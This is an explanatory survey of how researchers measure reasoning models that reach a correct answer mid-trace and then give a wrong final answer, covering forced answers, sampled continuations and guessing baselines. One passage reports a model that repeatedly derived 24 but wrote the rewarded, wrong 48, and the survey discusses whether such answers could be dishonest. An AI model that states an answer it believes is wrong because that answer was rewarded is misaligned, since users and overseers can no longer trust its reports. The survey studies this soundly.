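# Abandoned correct answers in AI reasoning traces: latent knowledge or chance hits

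## What does it mean for a model to abandon a correct answer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It abandons a correct answer when the right answer appears partway through the trace but the final answer is wrong. The model may have known the answer and failed to give it. Or it may have produced many candidates during a long search, one of which happened to be right, and had no more reason to favour that one than the rest. Which explanation we accept affects how much ability we credit the model with, and whether its wrong answer could count as dishonest.

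### How one trace comes to hold several answers

Developers make reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that get a reward more likely. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as depending on whether the output keeps to the required format, with markers around the trace, and whether the final response is correct. This reward does not grade the steps in between, so a model that proposes a wrong number, checks it, rejects it and ends on the right one gets the same reward as a model that goes straight to the right one.

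A reasoning trace is a kind of search. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes traces in which the model follows several paths, each ending in an answer to the original problem, before it settles on one. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check" tend to open a new path. An intermediate answer is a candidate answer to the whole question that the model holds before the trace ends, so the value of one term in a longer sum doesn't count.

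Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a second language model to extract the candidate answers from eight reasoning models' traces on mathematics problems. In a sample of 100 traces, it found 426 candidates, or just over four per trace, and human checkers judged 94% of the extractions accurate. In over 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next, the reasoning model either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. Abandonment is rarer, because the model must move from a correct answer to a wrong one and not return to the correct one later in the trace.

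The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes abandoned correct answers to weak verification. Models backtrack unnecessarily because they fail to recognise that an answer is correct or cannot reliably check it. Some discard a correct answer that the prompt supplied. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counted explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", and found them 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. The count includes abandoned approaches whether or not they had produced the right answer, and hard problems probably cause both the switching and the errors.

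### A worked example

For example, a model might be asked how many positive whole numbers divide 180 exactly. The answer is 18. Since 180 = 2² × 3² × 5, the factors 2 and 3 can each appear zero, one or two times in a divisor, and 5 can appear at most once, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 possibilities.

The model begins by writing 180 = 2 × 3² × 5, which leaves out a factor of 2, and counts 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 divisors. It then multiplies the factors back together, gets 90, restores the missing 2 and arrives at 18. It continues, "Let me double-check by listing them," but the list leaves out 12, 36 and 45, so it has only 15 entries. The model concludes that the formula must have gone wrong somewhere and answers 15. Its candidate answers are, in order, 12, 18 and 15, and 18 is an abandoned correct answer.

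In a second version of the trace (the bare version), the model rules out 12, writes "maybe 18?" with no visible working and goes straight to the list. The candidates, their order and the final answer are the same as in the first version (the worked version), but there a valid calculation supports 18. A researcher who only counts traces containing the right number would score the two alike.

### Three ways to observe an intermediate answer

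Researchers can read what the model writes, interrupt it and ask for an answer, or have it continue many times from the same point and record its final answers. Each method can miss an answer the model has, or produce a correct one that is only weak evidence the model knew it.

A voiced answer is one that the model writes in its trace unprompted. Reading voiced answers does not disturb the model's behaviour, but a model may settle on an answer long before writing it down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace: a language model reading the text, an interruption that demanded an answer, and a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the probe and the interruption gave the final answers of DeepSeek-R1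 and GPT-OSS well before the language model reading the text could identify them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at much closer rates, which were nearly the same for DeepSeek-R1. On easy questions, then, the lack of a voiced answer is poor evidence that the model has not yet settled on one.

Answers stated in a trace can also mislead in the other direction. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the language model GPT-5 sorted wrong traces by type of error. Its prompt included the correct answer and instructions to choose "overthinking" if the trace found that answer at any point without committing to it. A judge with these instructions could well treat the worked and bare versions of the divisor trace the same way. A careless judge could even mistake the 18 in the model's list of divisors for a proposed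 answer, when it is there only because 18 divides 180.

Researchers get a forced answer by cutting the trace and making the model answer at once. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this after every sentence. They keep the trace up to that point, add the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and let the model complete it. Ballon and colleagues cut at each tenth of the trace and measure the probability of each multiple-choice option. When Kang and colleagues cut traces just after a voiced candidate, the model gave a different answer in under 0.5% of cases. However, they had selected traces that ended correctly and repeated the right answer more than six times.

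The weakness of forcing is that it yields an answer even when the model has not formed one. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace. They treat these flips as noise and accept a new answer only after it has held for several steps in a row. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use a looser standard: they count a trace as "harmful overthinking" if any forced answer is correct and the final one is wrong, so one correct answer reached by chance is enough.

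Formatting can also make a model appear to abandon a correct answer. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often wrote an answer box inside its trace, which pushed the answer read off at the end towards option A. This lowered accuracy between the 90% mark and the full trace, even though the model had not revised its answer. The wording of the stopping prompt seems to matter less, since the overall patterns held across different prompts.

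Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that a forced answer can be wrong even when the model would reach the right one by reasoning further. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model held the right answer, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. The model's stop-now accuracy, the probability that an answer forced at that point is correct, was only 32.2%, and 64.4% of the forced answers repeated the planted number. Its continue-on accuracy, the probability that the final answer is correct if the model reasons on from that point, was 93.6%, against 94.4% without the planted sentence. A forced answer can evidently repeat the last line of the text, whether the answer there is right or wrong.

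Sampling many continuations gives a distribution of answers instead of a single one. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut each trace every 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), let the model finish 16 times from each cut, and recorded how often each answer came out. These frequencies show how likely each answer is and when that changes, but they measure where the model tends to finish. If most continuations of the divisor trace go on to make a faulty list, few will end in 18, even from a cut where the model has just derived 18 and would give it if forced to answer.

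Continuations also do new reasoning, so their success may owe little to the trace before the cut. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found traces by the small model Ministral-3 in which the model seemed to reach the solution at a definite moment. When allowed 4,096 more tokens instead of 1,024, the model solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of the trace. Bulut therefore compared continuations with attempts from scratch at the same total length. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs still showed a breakthrough that new computation could not explain. Small samples also add noise. With four continuations and a true success rate of 50%, three or more will be correct 31% of the time.

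### Knowledge, luck and the case between

Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but does not know the time. Knowledge requires grounds that connect the belief to the fact, and those grounds would normally lead to the right answer again. Similarly, a model that abandons a correct answer may have had such grounds for it or may have reached it by chance.

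On the first reading, the model had latent knowledge, meaning that it held information about the correct answer and could have used it, but did not express it in its final answer. The worked version of the divisor trace suggests this reading, because the model had the right factorisation and the right rule. On the opposite reading, the correct intermediate answer was a chance hit, meaning that the model had no better grounds for it than for the wrong candidates around it. In the bare version, 18 may have been just another number to try.

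Many real cases probably lie between latent knowledge and a chance hit. A model might give the correct answer, 18, a probability of 35%, give 15 a probability of 45%, and spread the rest over other numbers. It gives 18 far more probability than a random number would get, but 15 is still its most probable answer. This is partial knowledge, and if the model answers 15, that answer accurately reflects the probabilities it assigns.

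Sampling continuations of a trace can help distinguish these readings. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call an answer dominant when it is the most frequent one among the continuations, and they sort wrong traces by what happens to the correct answer. In an "escape", the correct answer is dominant at the start but not at the end. In a "failed rescue", it becomes dominant partway through and then loses that position. In a "stochastic miss", it is still dominant at the end but the model's actual answer is wrong, which fits latent knowledge fairly well. When the correct answer is "never discovered", it is never dominant, though it may still appear occasionally. That pattern fits a chance hit, but also partial knowledge in which the correct answer is the second most frequent throughout.

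Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, saw a similar contrast on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ran one continuation from each break in a trace. On one problem, the most common answer among the continuations was the correct one, 96, although the original trace had ended at 50. On other problems, the answers varied widely and the correct one appeared only sporadically, if at all. A count of traces in which the correct answer appears would not distinguish between these two kinds.

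Caldarella and colleagues give a general argument that abandoned correct answers are not lucky guesses. Guessing should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, yet they found their harmful pattern in 24% of free-form cases and 11% of multiple-choice cases. This is evidence against blind guessing, but weaker evidence against a model drawing from a short list of plausible numbers. The two formats also contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty and in how long the model reasons about them.

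### Five signs that would separate the readings

If the model had some hold on the right answer, the evidence should show it in several places.

1. Traces that end wrong should contain the right answer more often than guessing would put it there. The comparison can be with guesses made without reading the problem, or with fresh attempts by the same model, for which the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct.
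2. The trace should contain a sound derivation of the answer, as the worked version does and the bare version does not.
3. The answer should return when the model reasons again, from the start or from a point in the trace.
4. The model should have been more confident in the right answer than in the wrong candidates near it. If it held 12, 18 and 15 equally firmly, its confidence did nothing to single out 18.
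5. The model's internal states should mark the answer as correct, in a way that a probe can pick up and that goes beyond how easy the problem is.

These signs can conflict. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a training episode in which the model repeatedly worked out the area of a triangle as 24 but kept writing 48, which it also gave as its final answer. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so the model had earned reward for it. Anthropic traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The derivation of 24 was sound and the model kept returning to it, so 24 was almost certainly not a chance hit.

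The model also did not hide the conflict, since it complained openly in its trace that it kept writing the wrong number. A model that believes the answer is 18 but tells the user 15 differs in honesty from one that is mistaken. A chance hit on 18 is no evidence that the model believed it, and even latent knowledge is evidence only if it lasts until the model answers. In the worked version, the model had good grounds for 18 when it wrote the number down, but by the end it may have come to believe 15 because of the faulty list, in which case its final answer was an honest mistake.

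## How often do traces that end wrong contain the right answer?

Published rates range from about 4% to about 80%, mostly because researchers count in different ways. Changing only the denominator can turn a small rate into a large one.

### One result, several percentages

Suppose that 77% of traces end correct and that 3.4% of all traces reach the right answer but then end wrong. Only the 23% that end wrong can contain an abandoned correct answer, so the rate among wrong traces is 3.4 divided by 23, or about 15%. Both percentages count the same traces, but the 3.4% is a share of all traces and the 15% is a share of those that end wrong.

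Caldarella and colleagues force an answer at every line break and give their rates as shares of all traces. They also give each model's accuracy, so these rates can be converted to shares of the traces that end wrong. Dividing instead by the number of traces with at least one right forced answer gives the chance that a model loses a right answer once it has reached one. The table shows all three rates on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, for two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, and for DualMind-VLM, which also takes images.

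| Model and test | Traces ending correct | Abandoned, of all traces | Abandoned, of wrong traces | Abandoned, of traces ever right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 80% | 36% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 50% | 28% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 57% | 24% |
| DualMind-VLM, AI2D | 83.3% | 3.9% | 23% | 4% |

The choice of denominator can change which model appears to abandon right answers more often. On GPQA, Qwen3's rate is higher than InternS1's as a share of all traces, but lower as a share of traces that end wrong. The AIME rows deserve less weight because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

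Caldarella and colleagues also calculate how accurate each model would be if it stopped at its first correct forced answer. For Qwen3 on GPQA, accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 77.9%. This 22.1-point gain equals the abandonment rate, because stopping there corrects exactly the traces that were right at some point but ended wrong. The gain is not separate evidence that the model could have done better, since finding the right place to stop requires an answer key.

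### Promising thoughts and correct answers

The figure of about 70% comes from a very different kind of count. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied underthinking, their term for a model dropping a promising line of reasoning too early. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics problems, and also tested QwQ and the full DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA.

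To split the responses into "thoughts", they first read QwQ's output and collected expressions that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively". They then used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in each response and separate real changes of approach from habits of style. They counted each stretch of text between two real changes as one thought.

Two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each thought could lead to the correct answer if carried through. Each model received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rated its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

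A correct thought in this sense need not contain an answer. In the main example, QwQ worked through 25 thoughts on one problem. In the first, it noted that the given equations resembled those of two ellipses, which was a sound approach but not yet a candidate answer. It then dropped that approach, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess. Similarly, a model counting the divisors of 180 might correctly write 180 = 2² × 3² × 5, then switch to listing the divisors and never propose the right answer, 18.

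The judges also made mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested them on the last thoughts of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems, where the final answer showed whether the thought was right. The judges accurately classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones, so they accepted about 18% of the incorrect thoughts. If they made that error independently each time, they would accept at least one thought in 70% of responses made up of six incorrect thoughts, and in 99% of responses made up of 25.

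A judge's real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a problem will misread it repeatedly, and the error rate may differ between early and final thoughts. But judging errors alone could produce a figure close to 70%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the models had started on a correct approach. A second experiment gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues made QwQ less likely to switch thoughts, and its accuracy rose on all the test sets. This suggests that some of the dropped thoughts were worth pursuing, but it doesn't show how many.

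The rate also differs between models. Wang and colleagues score each wrong response by the share of its tokens that come after the first correct thought, and a response with no correct thought scores zero. The average score therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong responses that contain a correct thought. On AIME 2024, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 75.7%, so at least 75.7% of its wrong responses contained a correct thought. The full DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.0% on the same measure, and the more advanced models generally had fewer correct thoughts in their wrong responses.

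*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. A parser extracts a candidate answer from the trace, sentence by sentence, and a verifier checks whether it is correct. Reasoning that starts well does not count until the answer itself can be read from the text.

### The best stopping point in a wrong trace

In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how close wrong traces ever come to the right answer. They gave two small reasoning models 5,000 competition problems and split the traces at words such as "Wait". At each break they inserted a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found the final answer, then sampled ten short completions. The share that contained the right answer estimates stop-now accuracy at that break. Many of the wrong traces had a high estimate at one or more breaks.

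Taking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates what the model could do. Suppose a model's stop-now accuracy is 20% throughout a trace with 30 breaks. At any one break, five or more of the ten completions will be right only about 3% of the time, but this will happen at least once in about 63% of traces. Those traces would appear to contain a point where the model was at least 50% likely to answer correctly, even though its chance was always 20%. Longer traces have more breaks and so usually a higher maximum estimate, and wrong traces tend to be long. Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones.

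An and colleagues used a stricter criterion when they tried to repair the wrong traces. They cut a trace at the first break where all ten completions were right, had the model write up its answer four times, and kept a correct version if there was one. This corrected 15.6% of one model's wrong responses and 7.8% of the other's. Sampling noise cannot explain ten correct completions out of ten, since a model with a 20% chance of being right each time would get that result about once in ten million tries.

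A chance hit could still pass this test. If "maybe 18?" appears just before the break, all ten completions may repeat 18. Ten completions from the same break show how strongly the preceding text leads the model to an answer, but not whether the model had good grounds for it.

These repair rates also come from unusually hard problems, because An and colleagues used only wrong responses to problems that the model had failed in all four attempts. Wrong responses to problems that the model sometimes solves would probably contain the right answer more often.

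### Whether reflection destroys correct answers

Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, make a stronger claim about GPQA. They checked Qwen3-32B's output by hand and concluded that when the model erred, it had usually made a correct first inference and then gone wrong while reflecting on it. They give no count, and a correct inference could be one step of a solution rather than a full answer.

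An experiment in stopping traces early gives a rough check on how often wrong traces contain the right answer. It used a detector that ends the trace once the model ranks the end-of-reasoning marker high enough among its possible next tokens. On GPQA, the detector cut Qwen3-32B's output to 56% of its usual length and raised accuracy from 69.5% to 71.2%, a net gain equal to correcting about one wrong trace in 18. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it was about one in nine. If reflection had replaced a correct answer in most of the wrong traces, a well-timed stop should have corrected most of them.

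This comparison somewhat understates the damage from reflection, because the detector often triggers late and stopping early turns some traces that would have ended correct into errors. Even so, the gains are small enough to cast doubt on the claim that most GPQA errors began with a correct answer.

*The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, defines a "reasoning completion point" after which the length and meaning of the model's forced responses change little. This point usually coincides with the first appearance of the final answer, and further reasoning rarely changes that answer.

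Wei and colleagues took a trace in which the model had suggested 12 as the answer to an AIME problem, replaced the 12 with 16, and let the model continue 64 times. It ended on 16 in 49 runs and returned to 12 in only 11. When they made the opposite change in a trace that had suggested 16, the model ended on 12 in 51 runs. They describe 12 as the correct answer here, but the model had called it "just a guess", and their appendix lists it among speculative incorrect answers. The test therefore shows that a number tends to persist once it is in the trace, whether or not the model has good grounds for it.

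If a model usually keeps its first answer, it must rarely abandon a correct one, but those cases can still account for a good share of its errors. Suppose 80% of first answers are right and the model abandons one in ten of them, while nine in ten wrong first answers stay wrong. Out of 100 traces, 8 end wrong after a right first answer and 18 end wrong after a wrong one. So 8 of the 26 traces that end wrong, or 31%, had the right answer first.

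### Following every answer through the trace

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues track the whole set of likely answers, which reveals more than recording only whether the right one ever appeared. They cut a trace at points from start to end, sample continuations from each cut, and use these to estimate the probability of every answer. They call the resulting series of estimates the trace's "answer-distribution trajectory". In two of their four kinds of failure, escapes and failed rescues, the right answer is the most probable at some point but later falls behind another.

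The team sorted the failures of 16 open-weight models on four tests of school mathematics, algebra and science. They chart each model's breakdown without giving exact figures. Their main finding is that models with similar accuracy can have very different mixes of the four kinds of failure, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it loses a right answer.

These results may not carry over to long reasoning traces. Only one of the 16 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained specifically for reasoning, and each trace was limited to 600 tokens. The Qwen3 models that Wei and colleagues tested wrote well over 10,000 tokens per AIME problem.

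Sixteen continuations are also too few to rank two close answers reliably. The model with partial knowledge, for example, gives 15 a probability of 45% and the correct answer, 18, a probability of 35%. The correct answer will lead or tie in about 38% of samples of 16, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count a tie as leading. If the probabilities stay the same over five checks, the correct answer will appear to lead at least once in 91% of traces. Most of these traces would not count as "never discovered", even though the correct answer was always the second most likely.

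### Other choices that change the count

More frequent checks find more right answers. If a model's answer is right for only two sentences, a researcher who checks after every sentence will find it, but one who checks after every tenth will find it only a fifth of the time. Caldarella and colleagues check so often that Qwen3's AIME traces, which averaged 373 lines, each had hundreds of chances to be counted as containing the right answer. The first check comes before any reasoning, when Qwen3 was already right on 37% of GPQA questions and 25% of AIME problems. Some of the "abandoned" answers may therefore have come before any reasoning and been dropped as soon as it began.

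Many of these losses are also temporary. Caldarella and colleagues ended traces once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. By that point, 18.4% of traces had reached a right answer and lost it, compared with 10.1% when the models reasoned to the end, so at least 8% of traces must have recovered the right answer later.

Datta and colleagues, who discount brief changes, found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in 32% of queries. A model cannot abandon an answer without changing it, so the abandonment rate in their data is at most 32%. However, their tasks include choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changes, so the upper limit for mathematics is probably higher.

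The count also depends on whether researchers read the trace or cut it short and use the model's response. Cutting it short can miss a correct answer that is already in the text. In one case described by Wei and colleagues, the model had correctly written "Hence, the answer is 321", but when they ended the trace there, it started a new calculation in its response, made a sign error and answered 65. In one of their experiments, traces cut at 1,000 tokens led to responses of about 5,800 tokens, so the answers also reflected a great deal of reasoning done after the cut.

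Usually, though, the text shows how the correct answer was lost. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer every 500 tokens and examined 80 cases in which a correct answer became incorrect. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the output had degraded.

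A random change of answer is more likely to land on the right one when there are only four options, so multiple-choice tests should produce more traces that contain the right answer but end wrong. Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost right answers more often on free-form questions, but they compared only questions on which the model was right at some point. Their comparison therefore measures how easily a model loses a right answer and does not show which format has more right answers in traces that end wrong.

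Harder tests produce more wrong traces. They also produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to reach a right answer and to lose it. Caldarella and colleagues found that on image-based tests, the chance that a forced answer was still correct fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after the first correct one. Few traces on those tests run that long, and the ones that do probably come from the hardest questions.

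Zhou and colleagues report that extra reasoning starts to do more harm than good after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on the hardest. The counts behind these figures should be treated with caution because they don't fit their description. Zhou and colleagues say each count covers every change from a given length up to 16,000 tokens. A later starting length covers less of the same traces, so it cannot yield more losses, yet the number of losses rises from 31 to 83 as the starting length increases.

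Token limits can create cases that look like abandonment. If a trace reaches the limit after the model has written the right answer, it ends without a correct final answer, even though the model never rejected the right one. An and colleagues stopped their models at 8,192 tokens. Wei and colleagues allowed 32,768 in their later experiments to avoid this problem, but a higher limit does not help when a model gets stuck. In their earlier tests, Qwen3-32B fell into endless loops of reflection on 6.67% of AIME 2025 questions.

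Zhou and colleagues lengthened traces by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, which encourages it to reconsider an answer it was ready to give. They compared these traces with 312 that exceeded 8,000 tokens without prompting. Beyond 10,000 tokens, the forced traces had 1.42 losses for every gain and the natural ones had 1.31, so the added prompts seem to account for only a small part of the effect.

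## How many right answers would guessing alone produce?

Half of Qwen3's wrong traces on GPQA contained the right answer at some point, but a model choosing among the options at random could match that figure. The rate expected from guessing depends on how many answers a trace goes through and how likely each one is to be right by chance. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest place to start because the possible answers are few and known.

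### Multiple-choice questions

Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with c options. It considers m of them, chosen at random, and picks one of those at random as its final answer. If that answer is wrong, the right option is equally likely to be any of the other c − 1. The model considered m − 1 of these, so the probability that it considered the right one is (m − 1)/(c − 1).

If a model is only guessing, a trace that considers three of four options and ends wrong contains the right answer 67% of the time. With three of ten options, the figure falls to 22%. A trace that considers all four options always contains the right answer, whatever the model knows.

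Each extra option adds the same amount to this probability, so over many traces only the average number of options matters. On GPQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would produce Qwen3's 50% if its wrong traces went through an average of 2.5 different options. It would produce InternS1's 57% with an average of 2.7, and DualMind-VLM's 23% on AI2D with 1.7. These averages are plausible given how often Caldarella and colleagues force an answer, so the rates alone do not show that the models knew the answers they dropped.

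A rate below the guessing baseline is also hard to interpret, because a model that is good at identifying right answers will usually keep them. Suppose a model again considers three of four options at random, but chooses the right one 80% of the time when it is among them. Out of 100 traces, 75 include the right option and 60 of those end with it. The 40 wrong traces are the 15 that included the right option but dropped it and the 25 that never included it. Only 38% of the wrong traces therefore contain the right answer, which is lower than the random guesser's rate even though this model is better at identifying right answers.

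Real guessers also do better than chance, because the options give clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options from three tests without the questions. All 12 scored well above random guessing, and GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a test of grade-school science. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. The hidden question was how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the engine was right. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose a glass bottle, which was wrong.

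Other correct answers took more skill, as the models often tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, their reconstruction matched the original in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly, compared with 9% where they answered incorrectly. An options-only score therefore partly reflects real knowledge of the subject, and a researcher who subtracts all of it as guessing will overcorrect.

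It is also unclear how far these clues raise the baseline for wrong traces. Suppose GPT-5 gave the right option a weight of 55.7% on every four-option question and split the rest evenly. If a trace considered two options in proportion to these weights and ended on a wrong one, the other would be right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But GPT-5 would also score 55.7% if the clues identified the right answer on 41% of the questions and were no help on the rest. All the wrong traces would then come from questions without useful clues, so the baseline would stay at 33%.

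### Open-ended answers

Most mathematics problems come without options, so the baseline has to start from how often an attempt succeeds. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each earlier candidate has a probability of p = 0.1 of being right, at least one will be right 19% of the time with two candidates, 34% with four, and 57% with eight.

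Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, let a model attempt a programming problem n times and count the correct attempts. Call that count c, which no longer stands for the number of options. They then calculate how often a random selection of k of the n attempts would include a correct one. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate is

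1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

If 2 of 20 attempts are correct and k is 4, then 3,060 of the 4,845 possible selections contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 3,060/4,845, or 36.8%.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/20, into the first formula gives 34.4%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For example, take a problem with p = 0.5, where two attempts contain at least one success 75% of the time, and suppose a researcher has only two attempts from which to estimate that figure. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%, which is correct.

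The method is still standard. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies the same estimator to 256 attempts per problem. But the result depends on the sampling settings. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how varied the output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. Attempts used as a baseline for reasoning traces should therefore have the same settings as the traces.

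### Setting the success rate for each problem

An average success rate over a whole test gives the wrong baseline. Suppose p is 0.2 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, for an average of 0.1. At least one of four candidates is right 59% of the time on the solvable problems and never on the others. The overall rate is therefore 29.5%, while applying the average p to every problem would give 34%.

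The rate falls again when we look only at traces that end wrong. Suppose the final answer is a fifth independent attempt. Out of 100 traces, all 50 on unsolvable problems end wrong, as do 40 of the 50 on solvable ones. Only those 40 could contain a right answer, and 59% of them do, so the rate among all 90 traces that end wrong is 26.2%.

The difference can be much larger. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) describes two imaginary models that each average a 50% success rate. Model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. With four earlier candidates, 94% of model A's wrong traces would contain a right answer by the formula above. None of model B's would, because all its wrong traces come from problems it never solves.

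Real success rates are very uneven too. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At least one of four attempts would succeed almost always on the easiest problem, 53% of the time on the middle one and 2% of the time on the hardest, for an average of 52%. Putting the average of the three original probabilities into the formula would give 83%.

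Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that small language models had success rates close to zero on many mathematics problems. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across the test shrinks much more slowly because the hardest problems take so many attempts to solve.

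*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) describes this unevenness with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In its fits to real models, the parameter for hard problems is typically about 0.35. With that value and an average success rate of 10%, at least one of four candidates would be right 26.5% of the time, or 22.1% of the time in traces that end wrong. Applying the 10% average to every problem would overstate the baseline by more than half.

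### Two baselines

A correct answer that would be surprising as a guess from someone who hadn't read the problem may be ordinary for the model that produced it, so the two comparisons need separate baselines. The problem-blind baseline is the hit rate of guesses made without reading the problem. The own-ability baseline is the hit rate expected if each candidate in a trace were a fresh, independent attempt by the same model.

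Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so four different random guesses include the right one 0.4% of the time. If 10% of the traces that end in a wrong answer also contain the right one, the model's candidates depended on the problem. But the model may have had no better grounds for the right candidate than for the wrong ones, since picking four at random from 40 plausible numbers, one of them correct, would give the same rate.

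The own-ability baseline already includes whatever the model knows. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of two fresh attempts will be right 75% of the time. Suppose its wrong traces each have two earlier candidates, and 75% of these traces contain the right answer. They then add no evidence of ability beyond the model's success rate. Only a figure above 75% would show that the traces held more than fresh attempts would. Neither baseline applies directly to the 70% figure for underthinking, which counts promising thoughts.

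Matching the own-ability baseline does not mean that every hit is a chance hit. Some of the fresh attempts and some of the candidates may rest on sound calculations. The comparison covers a whole set of traces, so it cannot show which individual answers had good grounds.

### Guessing from a list of common answers

The case for a problem-blind baseline grew out of a result in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The study let models attempt problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On 128 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, Pythia-160M, a very small model, had coverage of 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. This might suggest that even this model can do much more mathematics than a single attempt shows.

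Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested whether guessing could explain such gains. They used the same 128 problems, and the same models' attempts, to compare three ways of producing k answers:

- Model sampling takes k answers from the model.
- Enumeration ignores the problem and gives the k most common answers in the test's training set, so every problem gets the same list.
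- The mixture takes a few answers from the model, at most ten, and fills the remaining places from the list.

They then measured the model's gain over enumeration as a share of the largest gain possible. This normalised coverage is the model's coverage minus enumeration's coverage, divided by 1 minus enumeration's coverage. A score of 1 means the model solved every problem, 0 means it did only as well as enumeration, and a negative score means it did worse.

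All the Pythia models did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct answers by Pythia-12B, the best of the models that fell below the baseline, and found invalid reasoning in nine. One problem asked how far a cyclist had ridden. The model multiplied 2 by 5 to get 10, wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x was 5, which was the right answer only by chance.

Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, did beat enumeration. With 1,000 answers per problem, model sampling covered 97% of the problems, the mixture of ten model answers and 990 guesses covered 91%, and enumeration covered 73%. Normalised coverage was therefore 89% for model sampling and 67% for the mixture. Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know the answer or can do little better than informed guessing. Their figures only partly support this, because replacing the 990 guesses with model answers cut the share of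 unsolved problems from 9% to 3%.

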